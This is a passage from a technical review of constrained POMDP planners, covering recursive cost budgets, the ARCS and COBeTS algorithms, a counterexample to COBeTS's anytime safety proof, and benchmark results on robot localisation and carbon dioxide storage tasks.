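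Kim and colleagues had already used d(h), which they called "admissible cost", in their offline planner, CPBVI. It gives every observation the same remaining budget, but only as a shortcut, because finding the best way to split the budget would mean comparing too many combinations of plans. They criticised an earlier method for discarding every plan that was over budget at an intermediate step, since a long-term constraint need not hold at every step.

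Under an average budget, a company that runs a thousand rovers and pays for wheels out of one repair fund should send them all into tunnel A, because the expected repair bill is the same as for tunnel B and the reward is 20% higher. The stricter limit suits an operator with only one rover, or one who has to justify each decision by what was known at the time.

### Why planning becomes simpler

The best policy for an ordinary constrained POMDP may have to be random, but Ho and colleagues prove that under the recursive limit, some deterministic policy is optimal if any admissible policy exists.

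Suppose an admissible policy tosses a coin to choose between two actions. The history records which action the agent took, so the limit applies separately to what follows each one. Both actions must therefore be admissible on their own. The agent can always take the action with the higher expected reward and earn at least as much as it would by tossing the coin. Making this change at every history removes all randomness from the policy.

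Ruling out useful coin tosses can greatly reduce the agent's reward. In the earlier bold-or-cautious example, choosing the bold plan 10% of the time earned an average reward of 1. Under the recursive limit, the agent is over budget as soon as the coin selects the bold plan. CC-POMCP corrects for this overspending, but under the recursive limit it is a real violation, so the agent can only use the cautious plan, which earns nothing.

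Dynamic programming also works again. It works backwards, finding the best decision at each point from the best decisions after it. Under an average limit, a planner that considers only the "rocky" case can't determine whether tunnel A is allowed, because that depends on the cost the rover would incur after "clear". Under the recursive limit, the planner needs only the belief and the remaining budget. It picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost fits within that budget. If no action fits, it sets the cost to infinity, which rules out any earlier action that could lead there.

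In the cave, this gives an average reward of about 6 for approaching tunnel A, because the rover would have to turn back after "rocky". Tunnel B gives a reward of 10, so the planner chooses it at the start.

Ho and colleagues prove that repeating these backward updates leads to the optimal reward. The proof assumes that the initial estimates correctly identify the combinations of belief and remaining budget from which an admissible policy exists. These combinations are hard to find because an admissible policy must stay within the limit after every future history, and there may be infinitely many histories.

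### How ARCS finds an admissible policy

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search (ARCS), computes a policy before the agent starts to act. It first finds a fallback policy that approximately minimises expected cost and ignores reward. It then builds a tree of histories. Each node stores a belief, a remaining budget, and upper and lower bounds on reward and cost. The agent switches to the fallback policy when it reaches the end of the tree.

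ARCS therefore needs to know how long the fallback can stay within the remaining budget d. If the fallback's expected cost is never more than C_max at any single step, then k steps cost at most C_max(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). The largest whole number of steps that fits is

k = ⌊ log(1 − (1 − γ)d/C_max) / log γ ⌋

With d = 1, C_max = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, this gives five steps. ARCS can certify the fallback forever if C_max is 0.05 or less, because the discounted total then never exceeds 1, or if the fallback's expected future cost is zero. A finite k shows only that the budget won't run out within k steps.

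The search repeats these steps:

1. It extends the tree. Half the time it follows promising actions and the observations that matter most for the remaining uncertainty about reward, and otherwise it picks actions and observations at random.
2. It updates the bounds from the ends of the tree back towards the root. A node's certified number of steps is one more than the smallest number among the outcomes of its chosen action. If no action fits the budget, the number is zero.
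3. It removes nodes whose lowest possible cost is over budget, and actions that could lead to such nodes. It also removes an action if its best possible reward is below the guaranteed reward of another action that ARCS has already certified for ever.

ARCS stops when it has certified the policy at the root for all future steps and the gap between the upper and lower reward bounds there is at most a chosen ε. Ho and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any policy it returns is admissible and has a reward within ε of the best admissible reward. However, it may run forever without returning one.

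One reason is that ARCS's safety test is conservative. Instead of C_max, it uses the fallback's highest total expected cost from any belief, which is easier to compute. Suppose the only available policy has a cost of 0.01 at every step. With γ = 0.95, its total cost is 0.2, so a budget of 0.2 is enough, and the remaining budget stays at 0.2 after every step. But the test requires 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4, twenty times as much, so it fails at every node, however deep the tree grows.

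The test is much easier to pass if the agent can reach a state where it incurs no further cost, such as the exit in RockSample. Cost here includes only what the cost function measures. In Ho and colleagues' version of Tiger, only listening has a cost, so the lowest-cost fallback is to open doors without listening.

ARCS can also run with a time limit. It then returns its best policy so far and the number of steps it has certified, which may be small.

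### Results against planners with an average budget

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS mainly with CGCP, an offline planner that finds near-optimal policies for ordinary constrained POMDPs and can mix several plans at random. Exp-Gradient is another planner that mixes policies. The researchers gave each offline planner 300 seconds to compute a policy. They also ran a version of CGCP that replans at every step, with 300 seconds for each action.

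A run counts as a violation if the remaining budget d(h) ever becomes negative. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that were violations, followed by the average reward.

| Problem (budget) | CGCP | CGCP, replanning | Exp-Gradient | CPBVI | ARCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cave (5) | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 49%, 11.87 | 0%, 8.39 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger (3) | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 100%, 1.81 | 15%, −11.11 | 0%, −5.75 |
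| RockSample (4, 4) (1) | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 30%, 10.38 | 0%, −0.40 | 0%, 6.52 |
| RockSample (5, 7) (1) | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 30%, 11.90 | 0%, 0.00 | 0%, 11.77 |
| RockSample (7, 8) (1) | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 32%, 10.03 | 0%, 0.00 | 0%, 6.61 |
| Tunnels (1) | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 48%, 1.35 | 90%, 1.92 | 0%, 1.03 |

ARCS found an admissible policy for every problem in the table. On every problem, CGCP's average cost was close to or below the budget, yet at least a third of its runs had violations. Replanning usually reduced the violations without eliminating them. In the smallest RockSample problem, it raised the violation rate from 51% to 78% and cut the reward from 10.43 to 1.68.

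Tunnels is a larger version of the cave. The rewards at the ends of tunnels A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the chances of rocks are 80%, 40% and zero. CGCP went through tunnel A 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there. ARCS never used tunnel A and chose between B and C according to what it observed in B. Its average cost was 0.44, less than half the budget, because a low expected cost after favourable observations didn't allow it to take more risk after unfavourable ones.

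The violation rate measures how often a planner overspends by its own estimates. The comparison favours ARCS because the recursive limit forbids this kind of overspending, while the other planners were only trying to keep average cost within budget. With the cave's 80% accurate sensor, the report of rocks is wrong in one in five of CGCP's violations, so those violations do no damage. Among runs counted as compliant, one in five has a cost of 10 because the rover acted on a wrong report of "clear". Average costs in the cave were almost the same, at 5.19 for CGCP and 5.00 for ARCS.

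### How much reward the stricter limit gives up

ARCS earned 2% less reward than CGCP in RockSample (5, 7), 17% less in the cave, and 36% to 39% less in Tunnels and the other two RockSample problems. Both the constraint and the search contribute to this loss.

Ho and colleagues' tests with a budget of 1,000, which has no practical effect, help separate losses caused by the stricter limit from losses caused by slow search. With this budget, ARCS earned 16.9 in RockSample (4, 4), as much as a standard planner with no constraints. Its search can therefore handle a problem of that size, so much of the 37% loss there probably comes from the stricter limit. In RockSample (5, 7), ARCS earned only 14.9 after 300 seconds and 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, compared with 23.9 for the standard planner. Slow search may therefore explain part of the loss in the larger RockSample (7, 8).

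ARCS is slower partly because it must treat the same belief with two different remaining budgets as separate nodes. In Tiger, where an agent keeps returning to a few beliefs, a standard planner can reuse what it has learned about each one. With the budget of 1,000, the standard planner earned 1.93 there and ARCS earned −1.4. In RockSample (11, 11), which has about 248,000 states, ARCS, CGCP and Exp-Gradient all produced policies that head straight to the exit without touching a rock.

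### Why not forbid every violation?

An even stricter rule would keep the actual cost of every run within budget. Ho and colleagues think this may be too conservative when the state is hidden, because some chance of damage usually remains. In the cave, a rover that gets a "clear" report still has a 20% chance of hitting rocks, at a cost of 10. A limit of 5 on every run would therefore rule out tunnel A after either report, unless the sensor were perfect. The recursive limit allows the rover to enter after "clear", and the rover can then exceed the budget only because the true state was hidden.

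This is a reasonable compromise for wheel damage, but it makes less sense for a battery that mustn't run out, which needs a limit on every run.

The recursive limit can be impossible to meet. In Kurečka and colleagues' example with a budget of 0.5, a policy that incurs no cost in the good state meets the average budget exactly. But no policy meets the recursive limit, because the bad state's unavoidable cost of 1 exceeds the budget. Haviv's proposed limit on every run has the same problem in Haviv's own example, where half the runs end up in the region with 20% bad time. Chong and colleagues argue that a constraint should apply only to the consequences of decisions. In Haviv's example, they would drop the limit in the region the agent cannot avoid and keep it in the regions the agent can choose.

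Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also limit expected future cost after every reachable history, but their limit depends on the current state, not on past costs. If a rover with a budget of 5 has already used 4, Ho and colleagues' rule leaves it 1, while a fixed limit of 5 would still allow it 5 more. Such a limit suits a collision risk that must stay low whenever a robot is near people, but not a fuel tank, because fuel already used reduces what is left.

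Gan and Mandal's agent sees the full state but may still need to remember how it got there. In their example, two starting states lead to the same third state, where a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the risky action, while one with memory can take it if the agent started in the second state.

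Finding a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. For policies with memory, Gan and Mandal give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem when the discount factor is fixed. For each state, it starts with too large a set of reward and cost pairs and repeatedly removes pairs that no policy could achieve. The resulting policy is within ε of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most δ. Unlike ARCS, this algorithm always finishes, but it requires a finite list of states, and a planner with a hidden state may have to consider infinitely many beliefs.

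## Staying within budget by choosing among behaviours known to be safe

ARCS must build a safe policy from single actions, and it may never finish. Engineers often already have controllers that do part of a job safely, such as driving to a wall without entering a danger zone. Constrained Options Belief Tree Search (COBeTS), a planner by Jamgochian and colleagues, chooses among such controllers. If every controller stays within its assigned budget, COBeTS is supposed to keep the whole run within budget, however early its search stops. Whether it does depends on which costs the assigned budget has to cover.

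### Options

An option is a ready-made behaviour that can run for several steps. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines it by the states in which the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. One example is a controller that docks a robot with its battery charger. The robot may start the controller only when the charger is in sight, and the controller stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. An option can also have a time limit. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can use single actions and longer options together.

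When the state is hidden, the start and stop conditions apply to beliefs. In LightDark, Jamgochian and colleagues' options include GoToGoal, which moves the mean of the robot's belief to the goal and then stops. Another, LocalizeSafe, moves towards the light but accounts for the robot's uncertainty about its position, to reduce the risk of crossing the line at 12. Running LocalizeSafe and then GoToGoal takes two decisions, whereas an ordinary planner would choose every move separately.

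### Searching over options

Vien and Toussaint (2015), in *Hierarchical Monte-Carlo Planning*, had already adapted POMCP to hierarchies of tasks, without a budget. COBeTS adds one. It extends CPFT-DPW, which simulates whole beliefs and adjusts a cost multiplier λ. One search query runs like this:

1. If a node has few options for its number of visits, the planner adds another. It passes the remaining budget to the procedure that supplies options, so that the procedure can pick one that fits.
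2. It selects the option with the highest estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, plus the usual exploration term.
3. It simulates the option until it stops, updating the belief after every simulated observation. It records the discounted reward, the discounted cost c̃ and the number of steps τ. If the option already has enough simulated outcomes, the planner picks one of those at random instead.
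4. It gives the next node a budget of (ĉ − c̃)/γ^τ and continues from there. At a new node, it estimates the remaining reward and cost with a default policy or a rule of thumb.
5. It adds the results to the averages along the path, then raises or lowers λ.

When the search ends, COBeTS returns the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget. Unlike CC-POMCP, it doesn't randomize its choice. In the earlier one-decision example with a budget of 0.25, it would always choose the safe option and earn 4, while the best randomized policy earned 5.5.

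While the robot carries out the option, COBeTS applies the usual budget update after every action, but resets a negative result to zero.

Suppose LocalizeSafe takes four steps in LightDark and its expected costs add up to 0.02 after discounting. The next option then gets a budget of (0.1 − 0.02)/0.95⁴, or about 0.098.

### How much smaller the tree is

If each node has A actions and each action has O possible observations, a tree that looks T steps ahead has about (AO)^T branches. Now suppose that there are c₁A options, each with c₂O possible outcomes, and that an option lasts τ steps on average. The tree then has only T/τ levels, and Jamgochian and colleagues give the ratio of the two sizes as

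(c₁c₂)^(T/τ) / (AO)^(T(τ−1)/τ)

For example, with five actions, two observations and a horizon of 12 steps, the ordinary tree has 10¹² branches. An option that lasts four steps can produce 2⁴ = 16 different observation sequences, so c₂ is 8. With five such options, the new tree has (5 × 16)³ = 512,000 branches, about two million times fewer. The two trees would be the same size if there were 625 options.

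The ratio of two million shows how much more of the possible future a search of limited length can cover. The search is not two million times faster, because simulating an option takes several steps and progressive widening keeps both trees far below their full size.

The options also have to be able to reach the goal. Sutton and colleagues tested a planner in a grid of four rooms, with options that each lead to a doorway. The planner found an optimal policy after two rounds of updates when the goal was a doorway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner also needed single actions, because the doorway options alone could never reach it.

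### The guarantee

Let tₑ be the time step at which option number e starts, and bₑ the belief at that point. Let Cₑ₋₁ be the discounted expected cost that the planner has charged so far. Q_C(bₑ, â) is the expected cost of choosing option â now, discounted from the moment it starts. Jamgochian and colleagues then define three conditions:

- An option is locally feasible for an assigned budget ĉₑ if Q_C(bₑ, â) ≤ ĉₑ.
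- An option is one-step globally feasible if Cₑ₋₁ + γ^(tₑ) Q_C(bₑ, â) ≤ ĉ.
- A policy is globally feasible if V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ, which is the original constraint.

Their Proposition 2 links the two conditions on options. Suppose the assigned budget is what remains of the original one, ĉₑ = (ĉ − Cₑ₋₁)/γ^(tₑ), and this is not negative. Then a locally feasible option is also one-step globally feasible. To prove it, write out local feasibility:

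Q_C(bₑ, â) ≤ (ĉ − Cₑ₋₁)/γ^(tₑ)

Multiplying both sides by γ^(tₑ) and adding Cₑ₋₁ gives the result.

Proposition 3 is the anytime guarantee that COBeTS is globally feasible if all its options are locally feasible for the budgets it assigns them. In the proof, COBeTS assigns each option the remaining budget, or zero if that is negative, so every option is one-step globally feasible by Proposition 2. Since this holds at every decision, Jamgochian and colleagues conclude that the whole policy is globally feasible.

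If this is right, the number of queries doesn't affect safety. After one query, the tree may contain only one option, but that option is feasible by assumption, and further search only helps to find more reward. Early cost estimates can't make the choice unsafe either, because even if they wrongly put every option over budget, the planner can safely pick any of them.

The proof of Proposition 3 has a gap, though. It applies Proposition 2, which requires a nonnegative remaining budget, even when the remaining budget is negative and has been replaced with zero. Suppose the original budget is 1 and earlier options have cost 2. An option that costs nothing is locally feasible for a budget of zero, but it is not one-step globally feasible because the total cost is still 2. Whether this breaks the guarantee depends on what Q_C includes.

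### What an option's budget has to cover

Jamgochian and colleagues informally describe a locally feasible option as one that is "guaranteed to satisfy a set cost budget while it is in control". But in their formula, Q_C adds up all costs from the start of the option onwards, including those of every option the planner chooses later.

If the budget has to cover all later cost, Proposition 3 is true but adds very little. The expected cost of the first option and everything after it is the expected cost of the whole run, so requiring the first option to be locally feasible is the same as requiring V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ, which the proposition was meant to establish. An engineer also can't check this condition by examining one controller, because it depends on which options the planner will choose later.

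If the budget covers only the option's own cost, the engineer can test each option separately. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, measure safety this way for an agent that sees the full state. They multiply the probabilities that each action is safe until the option stops, then average the result over the possible runs. An option with three actions that are each 99% safe scores about 97%.

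This score doesn't depend on later choices, so a neural network can learn it from runs of any policy. On a small simulated city map, a network trained in advance reduced violations during learning by 99%, compared with a method that used a cost multiplier. The method makes risky options less likely without forbidding them. If the agent were equally inclined towards two options with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, it would choose the riskier one 40% of the time. Because the score ignores what happens after an option ends, an option that drives a car safely into a dead end scores 1, even if every way out is dangerous.

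### How feasible options can add up to an infeasible plan

Proposition 3 fails if local feasibility accounts for only an option's own expected cost. The following counterexample is not from Jamgochian and colleagues' paper. A rover has a budget of 1, with no discounting. In its first option, the rover drives to a bend and looks at the road ahead. Half the time the road is clear, and the option ends at no cost. Otherwise the rover drives on over rocks, at a cost of 2. The option's own expected cost is 1, which is within the budget.

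| Road | Cost of first option | Remaining budget | Cost of second option | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rocky | 2 | −1, reset to 0 | 0 | 2 |

After a clear road, the rover has its whole budget left and starts a second option that spends 1. After a rocky road, it spends nothing more. Each option stays within its assigned budget on average, but the expected total is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, which is 50% over budget.

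This can happen only if the rover sees the rocks before it incurs the cost. If a single action cost 0 or 2 at random, COBeTS would deduct the expected cost of 1 in both cases, leaving no budget for the second option.

The mistake is to allow the rover a budget of 1 after a clear road, when the first option has already used up the whole budget on average. Kurečka and colleagues found the same kind of error in CC-POMCP. Resetting the negative budget to zero only hides the overspending. Costs are never negative, so the rover couldn't offset the extra 1 even without the reset.

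Gan and Mandal avoid it, much as Threshold UCT does, by dividing the current cost target among the possible next states. In the rover example, the first option uses up the whole target of 1, so the later targets must average zero. Since costs are never negative, the rover can incur no further cost on either road.

Repeating an option makes the violation much larger. The carbon dioxide operator's earlier plan had a 10% chance of a warning followed by a leak with a cost of 10, so its expected cost was 1, equal to the budget. Suppose the operator can reuse this plan as an option. If there is no warning, nothing is deducted from the budget, so the remaining budget is still 1 and the option is still feasible. If the operator repeats it until there is a leak, the expected total cost is at most 1.9 after two injections and 6.5 after ten, and it approaches 10 as the number of injections grows.

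### Keeping within budget on every observation path

The guarantee returns if each option keeps within its budget for every sequence of observations it might receive, and not just on average. Let K be the discounted cost that the planner charges for an option along one such sequence. If K ≤ ĉₑ, the new running total is

Cₑ = Cₑ₋₁ + γ^(tₑ) K ≤ Cₑ₋₁ + γ^(tₑ) ĉₑ = ĉ

The remaining budget therefore never becomes negative, so COBeTS never has to reset it, and the same argument applies to the next option. The planner charges at most ĉ in every run, so the average over all runs is also at most ĉ.

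This condition rules out the rover's first option, because it costs 2 when the road is rocky. A version that turned back at the rocks, at a cost of 1, would be acceptable. If the road were clear, the rover could still take the second option at a cost of 1, and the total cost would be 1 in both cases.

An option can meet the condition by comparing each action's expected cost with its remaining budget, and retreating when no other action fits. The retreat must also fit the budget. In LightDark, the robot retreats by moving back towards the goal when a reading suggests that it is close to 12.

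Options of this kind also satisfy Ho and colleagues' recursive constraint. After any history, every possible continuation keeps the charged total within ĉ, so the average does too. These options don't limit the actual cost of each run, because the planner charges expected costs.

Another way to restore the guarantee is to deduct an option's full expected cost when it starts, whatever the rover then observes. The rover could drive over the rocks, but its first option would use up the budget on either road, so it could not take the second option. Its expected total cost would be 1. This method guarantees only that the average cost, measured from the start, stays within budget.

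### A usable option in every belief

Proposition 3 also assumes that whenever one option stops, the robot can start another that fits the remaining budget. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains that a planner can chain options if each one ends inside the region where another can start. In practice, learned classifiers estimate these regions, so a hand-off can fail. If each hand-off independently has a 95% chance of success, ten in a row all succeed about 60% of the time.

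Hidden states make this harder because one observation can change the belief abruptly. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) presents a safety filter that corrects a robot's movements so that enough of the sample states in its belief stay out of danger. Vahs and colleagues prove that the filter limits the risk between consecutive measurements if a suitable control always exists. To extend the guarantee beyond the next measurement, they assume that no measurement turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. A measurement could do so if it matched the few sample states inside the danger zone much better than the rest, but they never saw this in their tests.

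Jamgochian and colleagues say that the options in their test of anytime safety were feasible from the initial belief. But Proposition 3 requires each option to be feasible in every belief where the planner might start it, with whatever budget is left by then.

One could check this by working backwards from the end of the task. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) describes such a calculation for problems with forbidden states and a fixed number of steps. A history counts as winning if some action avoids every forbidden state, whatever happens, and leads only to winning histories. If the empty history is not winning, no strategy can guarantee safety. For COBeTS, the calculation would have to cover every reachable combination of belief and remaining budget, and there are infinitely many when observations are continuous.

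### When the budget has run out

Once the remaining budget is zero, a feasible option must have an expected cost of zero. If cost measures the energy used for driving, a rover can meet this requirement by parking. A drone uses energy to hover, so each of its options should end on the ground and count the energy needed to land as part of its cost. Sometimes no zero-cost option exists, as when carbon dioxide keeps leaking after the operator stops injecting it.

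Strictly speaking, LightDark doesn't have a zero-cost move either, because a normal distribution puts some probability above 12 wherever its mean is. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, that probability is only about 3 in 10 million, but an exact guarantee would still require reserving a small part of the budget for it.

A robot that has a safe option may still fail to finish its task. In one of Vahs and colleagues' simulations, the robot stood still until its time ran out, because the direct route would have taken a large part of its belief through the danger zone. They got it moving by having it switch to the most informative direction when it had learned nothing for more than a second.

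Their filter doesn't run out of budget, because it has a fixed risk allowance, δ, for each interval between measurements. The probability of staying safe over M intervals is therefore at least (1 − δ)^M. In simulations where the robot located itself by bumping into walls, they set δ at 10%, because the robot would not move with a stricter limit. A ten-second run has 50 measurements, so the guaranteed minimum probability of staying safe is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The robot actually avoided the danger zone in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. Guaranteeing a 95% probability of staying safe over 50 intervals would require a δ of about 0.1%.

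### An accurate model and belief

All these calculations use expected costs, whose accuracy depends on the planner's model and belief. Suppose the LightDark robot's starting position has a mean of 4, but the planner assumes a mean of 2. The opening move of +5 then has a 6.7% chance of landing above 12. COBeTS would deduct 0.006 from its budget instead of 0.067, and continue with almost the whole budget. More search wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the simulated futures start from the same wrong belief.

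Even with a correct model, a belief made up of sampled states can miss rare dangers. Suppose an injection option has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak with a cost of 1. Its expected cost is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the budget of 10⁻⁶ in the carbon dioxide problem. If the belief consists of 100 randomly sampled rock formations, there is a 99% chance that none of them leaks and the planner estimates the cost as zero.

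Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, prove a bound on the error from planning with sampled beliefs that holds after a finite amount of computation. They also point out that an expected cost can hide dangerous states, so they use the average cost over the worst part of the belief instead. For the +5 opening with the correct starting belief, the expected cost is 0.006, but the average over the worst 1% of positions is 0.62. Both measures are zero if none of the sampled states is dangerous.

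### When the options are not safe enough

Jamgochian and colleagues say that having to write the low-level controllers is a significant limitation, and suggest that language models could write them. But then we might not know whether the resulting options are feasible.

Without feasible options, COBeTS relies on its cost multiplier. Jamgochian and colleagues say that dual ascent then steers the search towards a safe sequence of options and satisfies the constraint in the limit, but their propositions don't cover this case. If every combination of the available options exceeds the budget, changing the multiplier cannot produce a safe plan.

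The robot can also monitor its budget while an option is running, stop the option if it is about to exceed the budget, and plan again. Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting an option whenever switching has a higher expected reward never lowers the reward overall. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach a goal using options that each lead to a landmark. It takes 600 steps if it completes every option and 474 if it may switch early. The best possible route takes 425.

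That theorem is about reward, and a switch that increases reward may also increase cost. Treating cost as negative reward gives a similar result for cost. If the planner's cost values are exact, switching whenever this lowers the expected future cost never raises the policy's expected cost, though the policy may still be over budget.

Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge that safe replanning may no longer be possible by the time an option is interrupted. Suppose a drone with an energy budget of 5 units is flying over a lake, and the monitor stops the option after 4. If reaching the nearest shore takes another 3 units, landing safely will take 7 in total, which exceeds the budget. The monitor has to account for the energy needed to reach the shore and interrupt the flight while the remaining budget still covers it.

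## Tests in robot localisation and carbon dioxide storage

Jamgochian and colleagues tested COBeTS on four tasks. The real test of the anytime guarantee is the experiment in which every option was feasible from the starting belief. In most of the other experiments, some options could exceed the budget, so the planner also depended on its cost multiplier.

### Options for LightDark

Jamgochian and colleagues wrote four kinds of option for LightDark, where each step above 12 counts against a budget of 0.1.

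GoToGoal is safe because it takes the robot away from the costly region, but a robot that uses it first will usually miss the goal. LocalizeFast moves the mean greedily towards the light. If "greedily" means choosing the move that ends nearest to 10, the robot starts with +10, because 12 is closer to 10 than 7 is, and that move alone breaks the budget.

LocalizeFromBelow never lets the mean overshoot the light, which rules out the +10 opening but doesn't account for uncertainty about the robot's position. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the robot could jump by 5 and have a 16% chance of landing above 12. LocalizeSafe accounts for this uncertainty. A simple rule of this kind would allow a move only if the new mean plus two standard deviations stays below 12.

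The table shows a robot following that simple rule, assuming that every reading matches the position it expects.

| Move | Mean position afterwards | Standard deviation on landing | Chance of being above 12 | Remaining budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 2 | 2.00 | about 0 | 0.100 |
| +5 | 7 | 2.00 | 0.6% | 0.099 |
| +1 | 8 | 1.66 | 0.8% | 0.095 |
| +1 | 9 | 1.28 | 1.0% | 0.090 |
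| +1 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.6% | 0.089 |

This robot's mean reaches 10 with almost nine-tenths of its budget left, whereas the blind robot in the earlier table made the same moves and was well over budget by that point. But the rule limits only the risk of each move. A robot that took the full 2.3% risk allowed on every move would use up the budget in five moves, so a safe option also has to keep track of the remaining budget.

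### Stopping the search early

To test anytime safety, Jamgochian and colleagues restricted the robot to GoToGoal and two versions of LocalizeSafe. They varied the number of search queries and ran 50 simulations at each setting. COBeTS kept its average cost within budget and earned a high reward even with few queries. CPFT-DPW, which searched over single moves, exceeded the budget with few queries and met it only with more. These results match the planners' guarantees, which are anytime for COBeTS and hold only in the limit for CPFT-DPW.

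But the search may have contributed little to COBeTS's safety. A planner that picked at random among the same three options would probably have stayed within budget too, although it would have earned less reward. A more informative test would have put LocalizeFast back and rerun COBeTS at the same low query counts, to separate the benefit of safe options from the benefit of a smaller search tree.

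The test also measures only average cost. A robot that spends one step above 12 early in its run incurs a discounted cost of about 0.86. Five of the 50 robots could therefore do this without raising the average above 0.1.

### Finding the way by bumping into walls

In the two Roomba tasks, named after a robotic vacuum cleaner, a robot knows the layout of a room but not its own position or heading, and has to reach a goal region. One region of the room reduces its reward, and another adds to a separate cost, which has a budget of 0.1. In Bumper Roomba, the robot's sensor detects only whether it has hit a wall. In Lidar Roomba, the sensor measures the distance to the wall ahead, with more noise at longer distances.

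A robot with only a bump sensor has to move to learn where it is. Its TurnAndGo options turn it by a fixed amount and then drive it forward until it hits a wall. The collision narrows down its possible positions, but the robot may cross the costly region on the way. Suppose this happens from 20% of the positions in the belief, and that crossing the region costs 2. The option's expected cost is then 0.4, four times the budget. The same option could be safe later, once the robot has a better idea of where it is.

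One could make TurnAndGo safer by using the start condition that every option has. The robot would simulate the drive from each sample position in its belief and allow the option only if the average cost was within the remaining budget.

*When to Localize?* (2024) deals with a similar danger. A robot follows a path and decides at each step whether to move on or localise. It has to localise as rarely as possible while keeping its probability of failure below a threshold. Failure includes collisions during localisation.

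Lidar Roomba has Spin options in place of TurnAndGo. These turn the robot for different lengths of time and with different turning radii, so it can take readings in several directions without driving across the room. To reach the goal, the robot can use GreedyGoToGoal, which relies on its average estimated position and heading, or SafeGoToGoal. SafeGoToGoal adds a barrier function, a term that steers the robot away from the costly region as it gets close, but the barrier can still fail if the position estimate is wrong.

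### Filling a reservoir of unknown size

The storage task, Spillpoint, comes from *A POMDP Model for Safe Geological Carbon Sequestration* (Corso, Zechner and colleagues, 2022). Injected carbon dioxide rises until it meets a layer of rock it can't pass through, then collects in the domes on its underside. When one dome is full, the gas spills into the next. If the next opening is a fault, the gas leaks out.

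The operator does not know the shape of the rock layer or its porosity, which determines how much gas fits in a given volume. The operator chooses where to drill, how fast to inject, when to take measurements and when to stop. A measurement gives the height of the rock layer and the thickness of the gas at chosen places. It cannot show the shape of the rock where there is no gas, so the operator has to inject some gas to find out how much more will fit.

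The original version handles leaks through a penalty. The operator earns 100 points per unit of trapped gas and loses 0.1 points for each place measured. At any step with a leak, the operator loses 1,000 points, plus another 1,000 per unit of leaked gas. A single injection at the slower rate adds 0.01 units and earns one point, which offsets the points lost by measuring ten places.

The constrained version sets a separate budget of 10⁻⁶ for leakage. Jamgochian and colleagues' SafeFill option finds the smallest capacity among the rock formations in the belief, injects 90% of that amount and ends the project. InferGeology also injects 90% of the smallest capacity, but then takes a series of measurements.

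Suppose the formations in the belief can hold between 0.2 and 1 units, and the real one can hold 0.6. An operator who used SafeFill immediately would store 0.18 units, or 30% of the real capacity. If measurements first ruled out every formation that holds less than 0.5, the operator could safely bring the total to 0.45 units, or 75%. However, with Corso and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9, gas stored three steps later is worth 27% less.

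SafeFill avoids one of the problems with the anytime proof. It ends the run, so no later option can add to the cost, and its own cost is the total future cost. This relies on a simplification in the model, which calculates where the gas will settle and moves it there immediately.

Its safety also depends on the belief containing a formation smaller than the real one, or only slightly larger. If the belief consists of 200 random samples drawn from the same distribution as the real formation, there is a 1 in 201 chance that the real one is smaller than all of them. The 10% margin covers most of these cases if the real formation is usually only slightly smaller than the smallest sample. But if the margin fails in a tenth of these cases and each failure leaks 0.01 units, the expected leakage is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the budget.

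Corso and colleagues' own tests, on ten randomly generated formations, show how much depends on the belief:

| Method | Formations that leaked | Share of capacity filled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan for a single best guess of the rock's shape | 5 of 10 | 70% |
| Measure every third step, inject while no formation in the belief would leak | 1 of 10 | 82% |
| Tree search with a basic particle filter | 2 of 10 | 58% |
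| Tree search with an improved particle filter | 0 of 10 | 27% |

The second method is close to SafeFill without its 10% margin, and it still leaked once. The basic particle filter became overconfident because repeated measurements left it with too few distinct samples. The improved filter keeps drawing new samples, half of them from the original distribution, so it is less likely to lose the small formations that matter most for safety.

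COBeTS could choose among five versions of InferGeology, SafeFill and five single actions. Single actions have no built-in check on capacity, so the storage experiment doesn't meet the conditions of the anytime guarantee either.

### Results on all four tasks

Each cell in the table gives the average discounted reward, followed by the average discounted cost.

| Task (budget) | Runs | COBeTS | CPFT-DPW | CPOMCPOW |
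| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightDark (0.1) | 100 | 68.6 ± 0.7; 0.027 ± 0.015 | 5.9 ± 7.7; 0.000 | −9.2 ± 8.0; 0.032 ± 0.015 |
| Spillpoint (10⁻⁶) | 10 | 3.40 ± 0.66; 0.000 | 1.50 ± 0.39; 0.000 | 1.51 ± 0.40; 10⁻⁵ ± 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bumper Roomba (0.1) | 50 | 5.73 ± 0.67; 0.038 ± 0.038 | −4.76 ± 0.00; 0.036 ± 0.036 | −3.76 ± 0.42; 0.000 |
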